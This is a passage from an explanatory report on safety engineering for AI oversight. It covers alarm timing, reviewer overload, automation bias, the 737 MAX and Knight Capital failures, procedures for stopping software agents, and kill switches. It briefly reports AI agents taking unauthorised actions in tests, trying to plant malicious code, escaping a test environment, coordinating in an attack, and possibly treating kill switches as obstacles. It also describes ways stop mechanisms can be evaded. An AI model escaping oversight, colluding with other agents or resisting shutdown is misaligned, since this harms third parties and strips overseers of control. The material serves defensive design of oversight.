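If nobody responds by a deadline, the default is always an automatic step towards more protection, so a missed response never gives the AI more freedom. The clocks that measure the deadlines must run outside the AI controller, because the controller could otherwise stop them if it froze.

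HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, passes on industry guidance that each safety alarm should have a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same, and that operators should train in it. For example, the response could be "halve the feed", but not "investigate and take appropriate action".

Responsibility should belong to a post that is always filled. AI companies' public documents sometimes don't name that post. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines the safety frameworks that leading developers publish, together with related reports and laws. These sources describe a power to pause or restrict a model, or to fall back to a weaker one, but don't name who holds it. They do name an executive role that may authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit. The companies may have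 assigned the power to pause without publishing this.

### How much time a person needs

The operator's time between the alarm and the trip is

(trip setpoint − alarm setpoint) / heating rate.

The trip's setpoint of 225 °C follows from the damage limit, as calculated earlier. With the alarm 20 °C lower, at 205 °C, the operator has 20 / 0.5 = 40 seconds before the trip in the fastest runaway, when the vessel heats at 0.5 °C per second. At 0.02 °C per second, the operator has 20 / 0.02 = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

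In that time the operator has to notice the alarm, understand the problem, decide what to do and do it. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, cite a 2007 industry guide that recommends at least 20 to 30 minutes for an alarm that counts as a layer of protection, so neither 40 seconds nor 17 minutes is enough. Real plants have the same problem. Akintoye and Harrow simulated three faults in a xylene recovery unit. In one of them, a condenser lost its refrigerant and the gas leaving a compressor heated up from 62 °C. The alarm was set at 80 °C and the design limit was 120 °C. In all three cases the time from alarm to limit was well below the guideline, so they concluded that none of the alarms would be effective as a layer of protection.

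Nuclear regulators use a similar figure. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects protection to start automatically for faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes. Its guide, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), also quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency's example of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions in the plant. The Western European regulators' association counts the time from the event that begins the fault, while ONR counts from when the operator is made aware of it. ONR has put a new edition of its underlying principles, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), out for consultation.

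The 30 minutes allow for difficult diagnosis in a complicated plant, and ONR accepts that the operator of a simpler facility may justify a shorter time. The earlier fuel-tank example left five minutes for one known alarm with one known response. The reactor lies between these cases. Lowering its alarm to 201 °C would provide 20 minutes at the slower heating rate. Providing 30 minutes would require lowering it to 189 °C, which is below the normal operating temperature.

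Other design choices can reduce the operator's time. The optional timer described earlier, which trips the reactor after 20 seconds above 215 °C, would leave less than nine minutes at the slower rate.

Even with enough time, people are much less reliable than a good trip. HSE puts the probability that an operator fails to take the correct action on demand at 0.1 typically, and 0.01 at best, where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. If an operator were the reactor's only protection and always had enough time, damage would occur 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years, compared with once in 400 years for the trip alone.

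An operator can still make the trip's work easier. Suppose four in five excursions are slow enough for the operator to respond, and the operator stops 90 per cent of those. The trip then faces

0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14 demands a year

instead of 0.5, and damage falls to about once in 1,400 years if the alarm and the trip fail independently. A company that claims a risk reduction of more than 10 for the alarm takes on more duties. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the valve then count together as a safety instrumented system.

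The five-minute deadline in the table is consistent with the 20-to-30-minute guideline. The guideline limits how much protection a company may credit to the operator, while the deadline only sets how long the plant waits before the conventional controller takes over. The wait can be short because that step is mild.

### When the AI acts faster than people can respond

A software agent that makes five tool calls (uses of an external program or service) per second completes 300 in the 60 seconds that an alert engineer might need to respond, and 9,000 during a 30-minute review.

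A thirty-minute review delay is realistic. Carlucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's March 2026 account of how it monitors its internal coding agents, which gives a delay of about that length. The monitoring covers nearly all internal coding traffic, but it examines sessions after they end, so a warning can arrive after a reviewer has accepted the agent's code.

Carlucci and colleagues treat timing as part of the definition of loss of control. In their account, a company has lost control when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They applied three methods from safety engineering to a coding agent at a generic AI company. The first looks for gaps in published plans, such as the unnamed authority to pause. The second, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), takes each command that a person or a machine can give and asks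 how it could be unsafe:

- nobody gives the command when the situation requires it
- somebody gives it when it is harmful
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stops too soon or lasts too long.

A command to shut down an agent may work perfectly and still be unsafe because it comes after the harmful output. The paper lists several ways this happens: an approval procedure takes too long, a warning waits in a queue, routine messages bury it, or an automated pipeline has already passed the agent's output on. No component has broken in these cases, so a search for faulty parts would not find them.

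The resulting safety requirement is that, for any safety-relevant action, oversight must detect a problem and intervene faster than the AI operates. If it can't, the system must slow the AI down or hold back its outputs until oversight catches up. Taken literally, this compares a delay with a speed, so a testable version would require the time to detect and stop an action to be shorter than the time until it causes irreversible harm.

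Holding only the risky calls for approval reduces the agent's speed much less than slowing every call. To limit the agent to ten calls during a 60-second response, the company would have to allow one call every six seconds, a thirtieth of the original speed. If instead it held only calls that could do irreversible harm, and these were one in 1,000, the agent would run for an average of 200 seconds before reaching one and then wait 60 seconds for approval. It would keep about 77 per cent of its speed. This works only if the gate detects the risky calls.

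The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), examines how small, reasonable adjustments combine. For example, as agents produce more code, reviewers have less time for each change, while staff grant exceptions to permissions and remove monitoring rules that never seem to catch anything. The same pressures weaken all the safeguards at once, so a mistake that one of them would once have caught may now get past them all.

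Carlucci and colleagues based their analysis on public documents and did not confirm that these problems occur in practice. For the STPA part, a language model generated about 250 scenarios, which the researchers checked and a second instance of the model grouped into broader types. They did not estimate how likely any scenario is. The timing problem does not depend on such estimates, because it follows from the agent's speed and the review delay. CISA similarly warns that when AI directly influences industrial control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

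### How false alarms exhaust reviewers

The example monitor from the previous section produces about 1,000 false alarms a day. Reviewing them at three minutes each takes 50 hours. If one person can manage six hours of careful review in a shift, the company needs nine reviewers every day, including weekends.

Suppose five reviewers clear 600 alarms a day and the backlog grows by 400 a day. After a week, 2,800 alarms are waiting, and a new one joins a queue almost five days long. The reviewers can keep up only by spending less than two minutes on each alarm.

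Having just enough reviewers is not sufficient either, because alarms arrive unevenly. For a single reviewer who takes three minutes on average, with alarms arriving at random and review times that vary widely (strictly, an exponential distribution), the average time from alarm to decision is

3 / (1 − ρ) minutes,

where ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that the alarms fill. A reviewer who is busy half the time needs six minutes on average. At 80 per cent the figure is 15 minutes, and at 95 per cent it is an hour. A short deadline therefore requires reviewers who are idle for much of the day, and managers will be tempted to cut them.

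As a rule of thumb for overload in the process industry, the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives the example of an alarm flood that starts when there are more than ten alarms in ten minutes and lasts until the rate falls below five in ten minutes. A thousand alarms a day averages about seven in ten minutes. If they all went to a single operator at that steady rate, they would not start a flood, but they would prevent an existing one from ending.

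Filtering greatly reduces reviewers' workload. The second automated check described earlier would leave about 18 alarms a day, which take less than an hour to review. OpenAI's monitoring produced around 1,000 moderate-severity escalations in five months, or about seven a day, according to Carlucci and colleagues. But people then see only what the software passes on. Carlucci and colleagues therefore require that people also have access to unfiltered critical monitoring data. Reviewers could then examine a random sample of the actions that the filters dismissed.

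### Experiments on checking and taking over

People find rare problems hard to spot even when they have time. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for target objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. In the example above, nine of about 1,009 daily alarms are real, or 0.9 per cent. If reviewers missed 30 per cent of the real alarms, they would let through about three dangerous actions a day that the monitor had correctly flagged. Reading an agent's commands is a different task from searching an image, so the 30 per cent figure is only a rough guide.

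Another problem is **automation bias**, the tendency to accept what an automated aid suggests or to overlook what it doesn't mention. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to announce an event that the instruments showed to both groups, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it.

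Expertise reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The table shows how often their assessments were correct.

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
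| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

In a more recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. One group saw correct advice, and the other saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The second group averaged 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the first, although all the doctors had training in using AI. The trial was small and had no group working without AI, so it measures the harm done by bad advice and not the overall value of the model.

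These results matter for anyone who approves an AI's actions. A reviewer of agent-written code usually reads the agent's explanation together with the code. Carlucci and colleagues expect this to weaken even a careful review, because the reviewer ends up confirming the stated purpose. They inferred this effect rather than measuring it, but the experiments on doctors also suggest it. Reviewers could record their own judgement of a command before seeing the agent's explanation.

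Taking over control adds a physical delay. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton found that 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control of a simulated car at motorway speed when there was no emergency. At 20 metres per second, a vehicle covers 520 metres in 26 seconds. A deadline based on the average driver would be too short for the slowest ones, so it makes sense that the delivery van pulls over by default if its remote operator hasn't responded within a few seconds.

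A person who takes over from automation also may not be in full control right away. In *Transition to manual*, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to steer steadily again. The reactor's fastest runaway would reach its trip point in about the same time.

### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Two accidents show how a documented override can fail in use. The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. MCAS was conventional software, not AI, and it relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings made it push the nose down repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. All 346 people on board both aircraft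 died.

Pilots had two ways to override MCAS. Thumb switches moved the stabiliser back, though MCAS could then act again. A pair of cutout switches disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor, after which the pilots had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. According to the US House transportation committee's final report (2020), a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

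The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the unwanted stabiliser movement but not the sensor failure behind it. The test pilots therefore did not experience some of what the accident crews faced, including a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude.

The same override could succeed or fail depending on the crew and the conditions. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, another crew had the same fault, used the cutout switches and landed safely. The next day's crew countered MCAS more than 20 times with the thumb switches but never used the cutout. The Ethiopian crew did use it, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the stabiliser made the hand wheel extremely hard to turn, and the first officer reported that it wasn't working. Shortly before the crash, the electric motor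 was active again and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

Investigators disagree about how much the Ethiopian crew contributed to the crash, since the engines stayed near take-off power and the high speed made the wheel harder to turn. The US board criticised the Ethiopian final report for paying too little attention to the crew's performance. Either way, to use the override, the crew had to diagnose the problem correctly, control the aircraft's speed and apply considerable force while several alarms were sounding. The revised software, which US regulators approved in November 2020, compares two sensors, acts only once per event and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter with the control column.

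For the reactor, the equivalent mistake would be an action rule that requires the operator to close a hand valve nobody can turn against full flow. The response time in a rule should come from trials with ordinary operators under the heaviest load, with all related alarms sounding.

### Automatic action or human judgement

Automatic protection is faster and usually more reliable than a person, but it responds only to what its designers anticipated. A technician may smell a leak while every reading is normal. Anyone on site should therefore be able to trip the reactor at any time without first proving that the danger is real. Fear of blame can stop people from using this power. Carlucci and colleagues list, as one cause of delay, situations where a person knows the safe action but would face personal or organisational consequences for taking it.

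It is harder to decide whether a person should be able to cancel an automatic action. ONR says that operators should be able to start a safety action but not to negate a correct one. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 supports this principle. Emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators cut it back because a misleading water-level reading made them think the system was too full. On the 737 MAX, by contrast, the automatic action was wrong and the pilots needed to cancel it.

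ONR's principle applies to correct actions, but people may not know at the time whether an action is correct. Designers can compare in advance the harm from letting a wrong action proceed with the harm from cancelling a correct one. A false reactor trip loses some production, while cancelling a necessary trip could destroy the vessel, so the operator should have no way to cancel a trip in progress. A wrong automatic command that pushes an aircraft towards the ground can kill everyone on board, so the pilots need an override they can use in the time available.

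Stopping can be dangerous. Suppose the delivery van's camera fails on a motorway, and the risk of a serious crash is 3 per cent if the van drives on normally, 1 per cent if it stops in its lane, and 0.2 per cent if it slows down and uses its radar to reach the hard shoulder. Stopping in the lane is safer than driving on, but five times as dangerous as slowing down and reaching the hard shoulder.

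Software can have the same problem. An agent that replaces a customer file may delete the old version before writing the new one, and a stop between the two steps loses the data. It may also hold exclusive access to a database that other programs need. The gate should therefore let the agent finish or undo such a step, within a fixed time limit. (Shutting down an agent that has work running on several services raises further problems, which a later section covers.)

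### Degraded operation

**Degraded operation** is a state between normal operation and a full stop, in which the system continues with less speed, less authority or fewer functions. The first and third rules in the reactor's table are examples. A database agent could also continue to read records while its changes wait for approval.

Carlucci and colleagues require an AI system to halt its task or move to a degraded mode with closer oversight when the problem falls outside the range for which developers have validated the system. If the AI turns out to be more capable than its safeguards allow for, the company must strengthen them or limit the AI to what the existing safeguards can cover. CISA similarly asks that AI systems in industrial plants fail gracefully, without disrupting critical operations.

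An unnecessary switch to degraded operation causes far less lost production than an unnecessary trip. If the conventional controller produces 5 per cent less than the AI, each day under it loses the equivalent of 1.2 hours of production. If a trip loses 12 hours, ten unnecessary days under the conventional controller lose as much as one unnecessary trip.

The fallback has to work when it is needed, and operators have to be able to run it. CISA warns that operators who depend on AI can lose the skills to run equipment without it. The reactor's crew could practise by running one eight-hour shift a month without the AI, which would lose about 24 minutes of production.

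Degraded operation also needs a time limit. The conventional controller may handle steady running well but cope badly with a change of raw material, and the crew will not keep up close monitoring of the vessel for a month. The rule could allow 24 hours under the conventional controller, then require an orderly shutdown unless the shift manager and the safety engineer both approve an extension and record the reason.

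## Stopping software agents

When the reactor trips, the closed valves keep raw material out even if the AI controller continues to send commands. Stopping a software agent achieves less, because the agent acts through other systems, which still carry out the instructions they have already received.

Suppose an AI agent pays a company's suppliers, processing six invoices a minute at an average of $2,000 each. At 9:40 a.m. it starts reading a corrupted list of bank accounts, so any payment from then on may go to the wrong account. At 10:00 somebody notices and ends the agent's process (the running program). Since 9:40, the agent has issued 120 payment instructions, passed 50 other invoices to a second agent, and scheduled a job to pay 30 more that evening.

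| Where the payments are at 10:00 | Number | Value | What happens if only the process ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed by the bank | 60 | $120,000 | The money has already gone |
| Pending at the bank | 25 | $50,000 | The bank pays them at 11:00 |
| In the company's own queue | 35 | $70,000 | The queue software sends them as usual |
| With the second agent | 50 | $100,000 | The second agent pays them |
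| In the scheduled job | 30 | $60,000 | They go out at 18:00 |

Only $120,000 has left the company when the process ends. The other $280,000, or 70 per cent of the total, leaves afterwards unless someone acts.

The agent's login token, a temporary digital key, is valid for eight hours, so any program with a copy can keep making payments after the agent's process stops. A contractor may be running a copy of the agent on its own servers. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, an opinion article, uses a similar payment example and warns that a quiet dashboard can make the problem seem over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

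### Taking the payment agent through a stop

A full stop of the payment agent has seven steps:

1. **Halt new actions.** A gate outside the agents refuses every new payment, and the finance team freezes the queue and the scheduler.
2. **Revoke credentials.** The login service cancels the keys of both agents and of any copies.
3. **Cut network and model access.** The agents' machines lose all connections except one for investigators, and the model provider stops answering the agents' requests.
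4. **Cancel pending transactions.** The finance team asks the bank to withdraw the 25 pending payments before 11:00.
5. **Check completed transactions.** The team compares the bank's own statement with the invoices and asks the bank to recall the wrong payments. It may not get all the money back.
6. **Preserve evidence.** Investigators copy the agents' instructions, messages, commands and software versions.
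7. **Restart under separate approval.** Someone outside the team that runs the agent decides when it may resume.

The bank's deadline is an hour away, so one person should start cancelling payments while others deal with the credentials. That person needs a separate login to the bank, because step 2 disables the agent's.

Revoking a token may not take effect at once, because some services accept a signed token until it expires, without checking whether the issuer has revoked it. At its normal rate of six payments a minute, the agent could make up to 2,880 more payments with an eight-hour token, compared with 90 with a 15-minute token.

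Stopping an agent can also destroy evidence. Switching a machine off erases its working memory, so investigators usually prefer to disconnect it from the network and leave it running. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a developer under a federal stop order to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its operating records.

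Restarting the agent without checking its unfinished work can repeat the damage. The 35 queued payments would go out as soon as the queue reopened, so somebody has to delete or approve each one first. The agent might also pay an invoice twice if it stopped after the bank paid the invoice but before the agent marked it as paid.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had to stop agents in this way after they took unauthorised actions on the internet during its tests. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute declared an incident, ended the tests and quarantined the testing environments. Later the same day it disabled access to the models for all users. In the most serious case, the institute reports, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but a human maintainer refused it. If the maintainer had accepted the code,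 ending the tests would not have removed it. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

### The UK guidance of August 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unsanctioned actions. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent's activity immediately. The NCSC says that, besides stopping the agent's process, organisations may need controls that quickly restrict its network access and interrupt its communication with the model, as in step 3 above.

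Much of the other advice makes a stop easier to carry out:

- Each agent has its own identity, so staff can revoke its access without locking out people or other agents.
- Credentials last as short a time as possible. A proxy, an intermediary program, can add them to requests so that the agent never holds them.
- The network blocks every connection that the organisation has not specifically allowed.
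- Logs are protected and, where possible, impossible to alter.
- Named people or groups are responsible for the agent's activity.

The NCSC ranks network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access to no external network, where the model runs locally. The payment agent cannot work at the strictest level because it has to reach the bank. The company could allow it to connect only to the bank, the invoice system and the model provider, which leaves three connections to cut in an emergency.

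The NCSC also suggests running new agents during office hours at first, when more people are available to oversee them. It advises against relying only on the safeguards built into a model, because they may fail or be bypassed. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that organisations should, where possible, separate the systems that run the agent from those that run the model. The NCSC had earlier advised teams to decide before deployment who can stop an agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

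This is all advice, and the NCSC expects formal guidance to replace it. Each company still has to decide how many seconds "immediately" means for its own agents. A trading failure in 2012 shows how expensive a delay can be.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing software went out of control for about 45 minutes. The software was ordinary automation, but the case is useful here because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) documented it in detail in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

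The cause was a small mistake in the days before, when a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that activated it. The function was supposed to stop sending orders once a customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares in 2005 and had not retested the function.

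When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders without stopping. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, about $10 million for each minute of the fault.

Knight had several chances to stop sooner. From 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. Senior staff saw the positions growing after the market opened, but their monitoring tool gave no automatic warnings, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

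Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. Staff should cut a failing system's connection to the market before they try returning to an earlier version of the software.

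The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the account to any control that could block orders. If the positions grew evenly, they increased by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the limit could have acted within about a second. Knight did have automatic shutdowns for some strategies in another part of the firm.

OpenAI has adopted a rule that makes pausing the default, which Knight lacked. According to Gulf News, when one of OpenAI's most severe alerts goes off, staff should pause the activity that triggered it unless they establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. At Knight, a 30-minute wait would have lasted two-thirds of the incident and cost roughly $300 million.

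The payment agent needs a limit on payments to bank accounts whose details have recently changed, such as $20,000 an hour. It would have reached that limit after ten payments, or 100 seconds. A limit on total volume would not have caught the fault, because the agent was paying the usual number of invoices.

### Rule 15c3-5 and exclusive control

The SEC had adopted a rule in November 2010 to prevent this kind of failure. Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges. Their controls must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look erroneous or duplicated. Each broker must also describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

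Paragraph (d) puts these controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Customers often send orders to an exchange under a broker's identity. If a customer's own software were the only check, the customer could raise a limit or switch the check off just when it was losing money. Under the rule, only the broker can make those changes. As a narrow exception, a broker may hand certain regulatory checks, but not the financial limits, to a customer that is itself a registered broker, if they agree to this in a written contract.

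The same division suits the payment agent. The company should control the gate's limits, and neither the agent nor its vendor should be able to change them. If the vendor can update the gate remotely, the gate is still a useful check, but the company does not have exclusive control of it.

Knight had exclusive control over its router and its limits. But the SEC found that it lacked adequate controls at the router, that no automatic link connected its capital limits to its orders, and that its reviews had missed these gaps. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

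### From a single account to a data centre

Knight could have stopped its router by disconnecting it from the exchanges. But several organisations may each control part of what keeps an AI agent running. In *AI Kill Switches* (November 2026), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describe "intervention levels" that range from software and networks to chips and buildings. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who are technically able to stop the AI but may be neither its developer nor its owner.

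The table applies this scheme to the payment agent. The owners, times and side effects are rough estimates for an ordinary cloud service.

| Level | Narrow stop | Broad stop | Who holds the switch | Likely time | What a broad stop disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Suspend the agent's account | Withdraw the model from all customers | Model provider | Seconds to minutes | Every service that uses the model |
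| Agent software | Block one agent | Block every agent that runs on the same software | Company running the agent | Seconds to minutes on machines it manages | Other agents' work, such as customer support |
| Network | Block one internet address | Disconnect many addresses | Company, cloud provider or internet provider | Minutes at the company's own firewall, hours if other operators must act | Unrelated services at those addresses |
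| Chip | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect thousands | Data-centre operator | Minutes, once the operator has found the right chips | Other customers' work |
| Data centre | Shut down one hall | Cut power to the whole site | Data-centre operator or power company | Minutes to hours, because of backup power | Everything the site hosts |

Disconnecting one chip may not stop the payment agent. A large model typically runs on many chips that serve many customers at once, so the provider's software can send the agent's next request to another chip. The disconnection would then mainly interrupt other customers' work. Suspending the agent's account is faster and less disruptive.

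Feldgoise and colleagues say that whoever orders a stop needs to know where the incident comes from, which intervention will halt it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. They add that the right stop depends on the incident. If a malicious customer is using a commercial model, blocking the customer's internet address or access to the model may be enough. An agent that has left its test environment without the company's knowledge may require several broader stops and more coordination.

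Security companies already sell tools that stop individual agents. In November 2026, CrowdStrike launched one that ends an agent, prevents it from restarting and cuts off its access to the customer's network, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* reports that the first version acts at a gateway and that control on the machine itself will follow. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews that the harder problem is knowing in time which agent to stop. The descriptions of the tool are CrowdStrike's own, and neither article reports an independent test.

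Stopping agents one at a time may also be too slow. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated cyber security test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* cites an investigation by the research organisation METR, which found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to work separately had communicated with each other, and about 700 had joined the attack. A company running many agents therefore needs to be able to revoke a whole group's access at once and prove that the group's activity has ended.

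### When the model runs in many places

Ben Bergen, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argues that a kill switch suits an assembly line with one power source much better than a language model. In KPBS's *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations* (2026), he points out that a model may run in several data centres around the world. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) adds that data centres have backup systems designed to keep work going through an outage.

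Software agents are harder to stop because they can switch models. The software around a model, called a harness, gives it memory and tools. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen says that a harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can switch to another company's model if one stops responding. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be guaranteed to work. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND says in the same article that stopping AI in one building or data centre could be "trivially easy".

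For the payment agent, the company can overcome this objection with a narrower stop that blocks payments from its bank account. All the money passes through that account, so the company doesn't have to find every computer that runs the model, and the agent can't get around the block by changing models. The objection still holds for an agent on unknown machines that attacks other people's systems. Its victims can block it, but there is no single point where anyone can stop it.

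### The stop mechanism as a target

An attacker who controls a stop mechanism can disable it or use it to shut down a healthy service. The agent might also interfere with the mechanism. Bergen notes that in some recent incidents models reconfigured software inside the companies running them. He suggests that a model could treat a software kill switch as an obstacle to its task.

Protected access deals with much of this risk. The stop should run on separate equipment, under accounts that the agent cannot use or create. Engineers can also design the stop so that disabling it halts the agent. For example, the payment gate could work only while it holds a permit that a separate service renews every 60 seconds. If an attacker disabled that service, the agent could make at most six more payments. This design would cause some unnecessary stops. A renewal service that works 99.9 per cent of the time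 would halt payments for almost nine hours a year.

This design does not protect against someone who can issue false permits, and it leaves the company vulnerable to deliberate false stops. Wrongly stopping one payment agent delays some invoices, so it is reasonable to let one employee order a stop. Withdrawing a model from every customer does far more damage, so the provider should require at least two people with separate credentials to approve it.

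### Services that depend on the model

In 2026, the US government used an export-control order to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its Claude models. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* reports that Anthropic could not separate US users from others, so it disabled the models for everyone, and British users lost access without warning. A provider needs a way to tell users apart before it can cut off only some of them.

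Dependence on one model makes such a stop more harmful. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that companies' workflows could be disrupted overnight. Smaller firms are more exposed because they are more likely to rely on the same few models. The consultancy Gartner advises companies to design processes that keep working if a vendor has to go offline.

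Automatically switching to a second vendor's model would meet that advice, but it could also defeat a safety stop. If the company stops the payment agent because it is using corrupted bank details, a replacement model will read the same details and continue the damage. The automatic switch should therefore work only for ordinary outages. After a safety stop, the company should fall back on people paying the most urgent invoices by hand, or on a conventional program that pays only accounts someone has checked.

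A tested fallback of this kind answers the objection for one company, but answers it less well when a stop affects a whole market. If two providers each serve 40 per cent of customers and one goes offline, moving all its customers to the other would double that provider's demand. This could happen even if each customer had tested its fallback successfully on its own.

A stop also interrupts useful work. According to the Finnish magazine ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*, the security company Check Point argues that a kill switch should be the last resort. It favours an immediate automatic stop when an attacker has hijacked an agent. For the more common case of an agent that pursues its task too eagerly, it proposes blocking the dangerous action and offering a safe alternative. In Check Point's own experiments, the combination prevented attacks about as well as blocking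 alone, and agents finished almost as many tasks as they did without protection. The company sells security products, and the experiments took place in a research setting. Check Point also warns that oversensitive stops encourage people to bypass them, which is consistent with the experience of industrial plants.

### Models that the developer can no longer reach

A developer can suspend accounts on its own servers, but this doesn't stop a model that people have downloaded. Mondaq notes that stopping software on a local device requires remote access to the device and a user who doesn't disable the mechanism. A person who wants to keep a dangerous model running has a reason to disable it. When the British government rejected a proposed kill-switch power, it argued that blocking models in Britain would not prevent people from building or misusing them elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Why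 kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*.

Narrower stops, protected access and tested fallbacks do not solve this problem, but controls in chips might reach some downloaded models. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches and limits on connections between chips among possible controls at data centres. An earlier proposal, described in HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*, would give AI chips a digital licence that a regulator must renew periodically. The article warns that such switches could become a "juicy target" for hackers.

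Licences would also be slow in an emergency. If the regulator renewed them every 30 days, a chip could keep running for up to 30 days after the regulator decided to stop it. Daily renewal would shorten the delay to a day, but if the renewal system then failed for more than a day, every licensed chip would shut down. Chips without the mechanism would be unaffected either way. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that, even where a switch exists, researchers don't yet know whether people could stop an AI system designed to evade them.

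## Rules for bypassing a safeguard

Technicians sometimes have to disable a safeguard. They cannot replace the reactor's temperature sensor while the trip depends on it, and they cannot check that a shut-off valve closes fully without stopping the plant or sending the flow around the valve. A bypass lets them do this work while the reactor runs, but leaves the reactor unprotected in the meantime. AI developers face a similar choice when they switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do.

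### Why a ban makes things worse

Some protective functions would stop a plant from ever starting if they weren't bypassed. For example, a pump's outlet pressure is zero until it runs, so designers suppress its low-pressure trip for the first half-minute or so. Faulty sensors are another common reason for a bypass. A loose connection might make the reactor's temperature reading jump to 230 °C several times a week. Until somebody replaces the part, each false trip loses 12 hours of production.

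Testing also requires bypasses. A company that banned them could test the complete trip only when the plant was already down, perhaps every four years. The average probability of failure on demand (PFD) would then be 0.01 × 4 / 2 = 0.02. With an annual test that required an eight-hour bypass, the average PFD would be about 0.005 + 8/8,760 = 0.0059. The ban would make the trip more than three times as likely to fail when needed.

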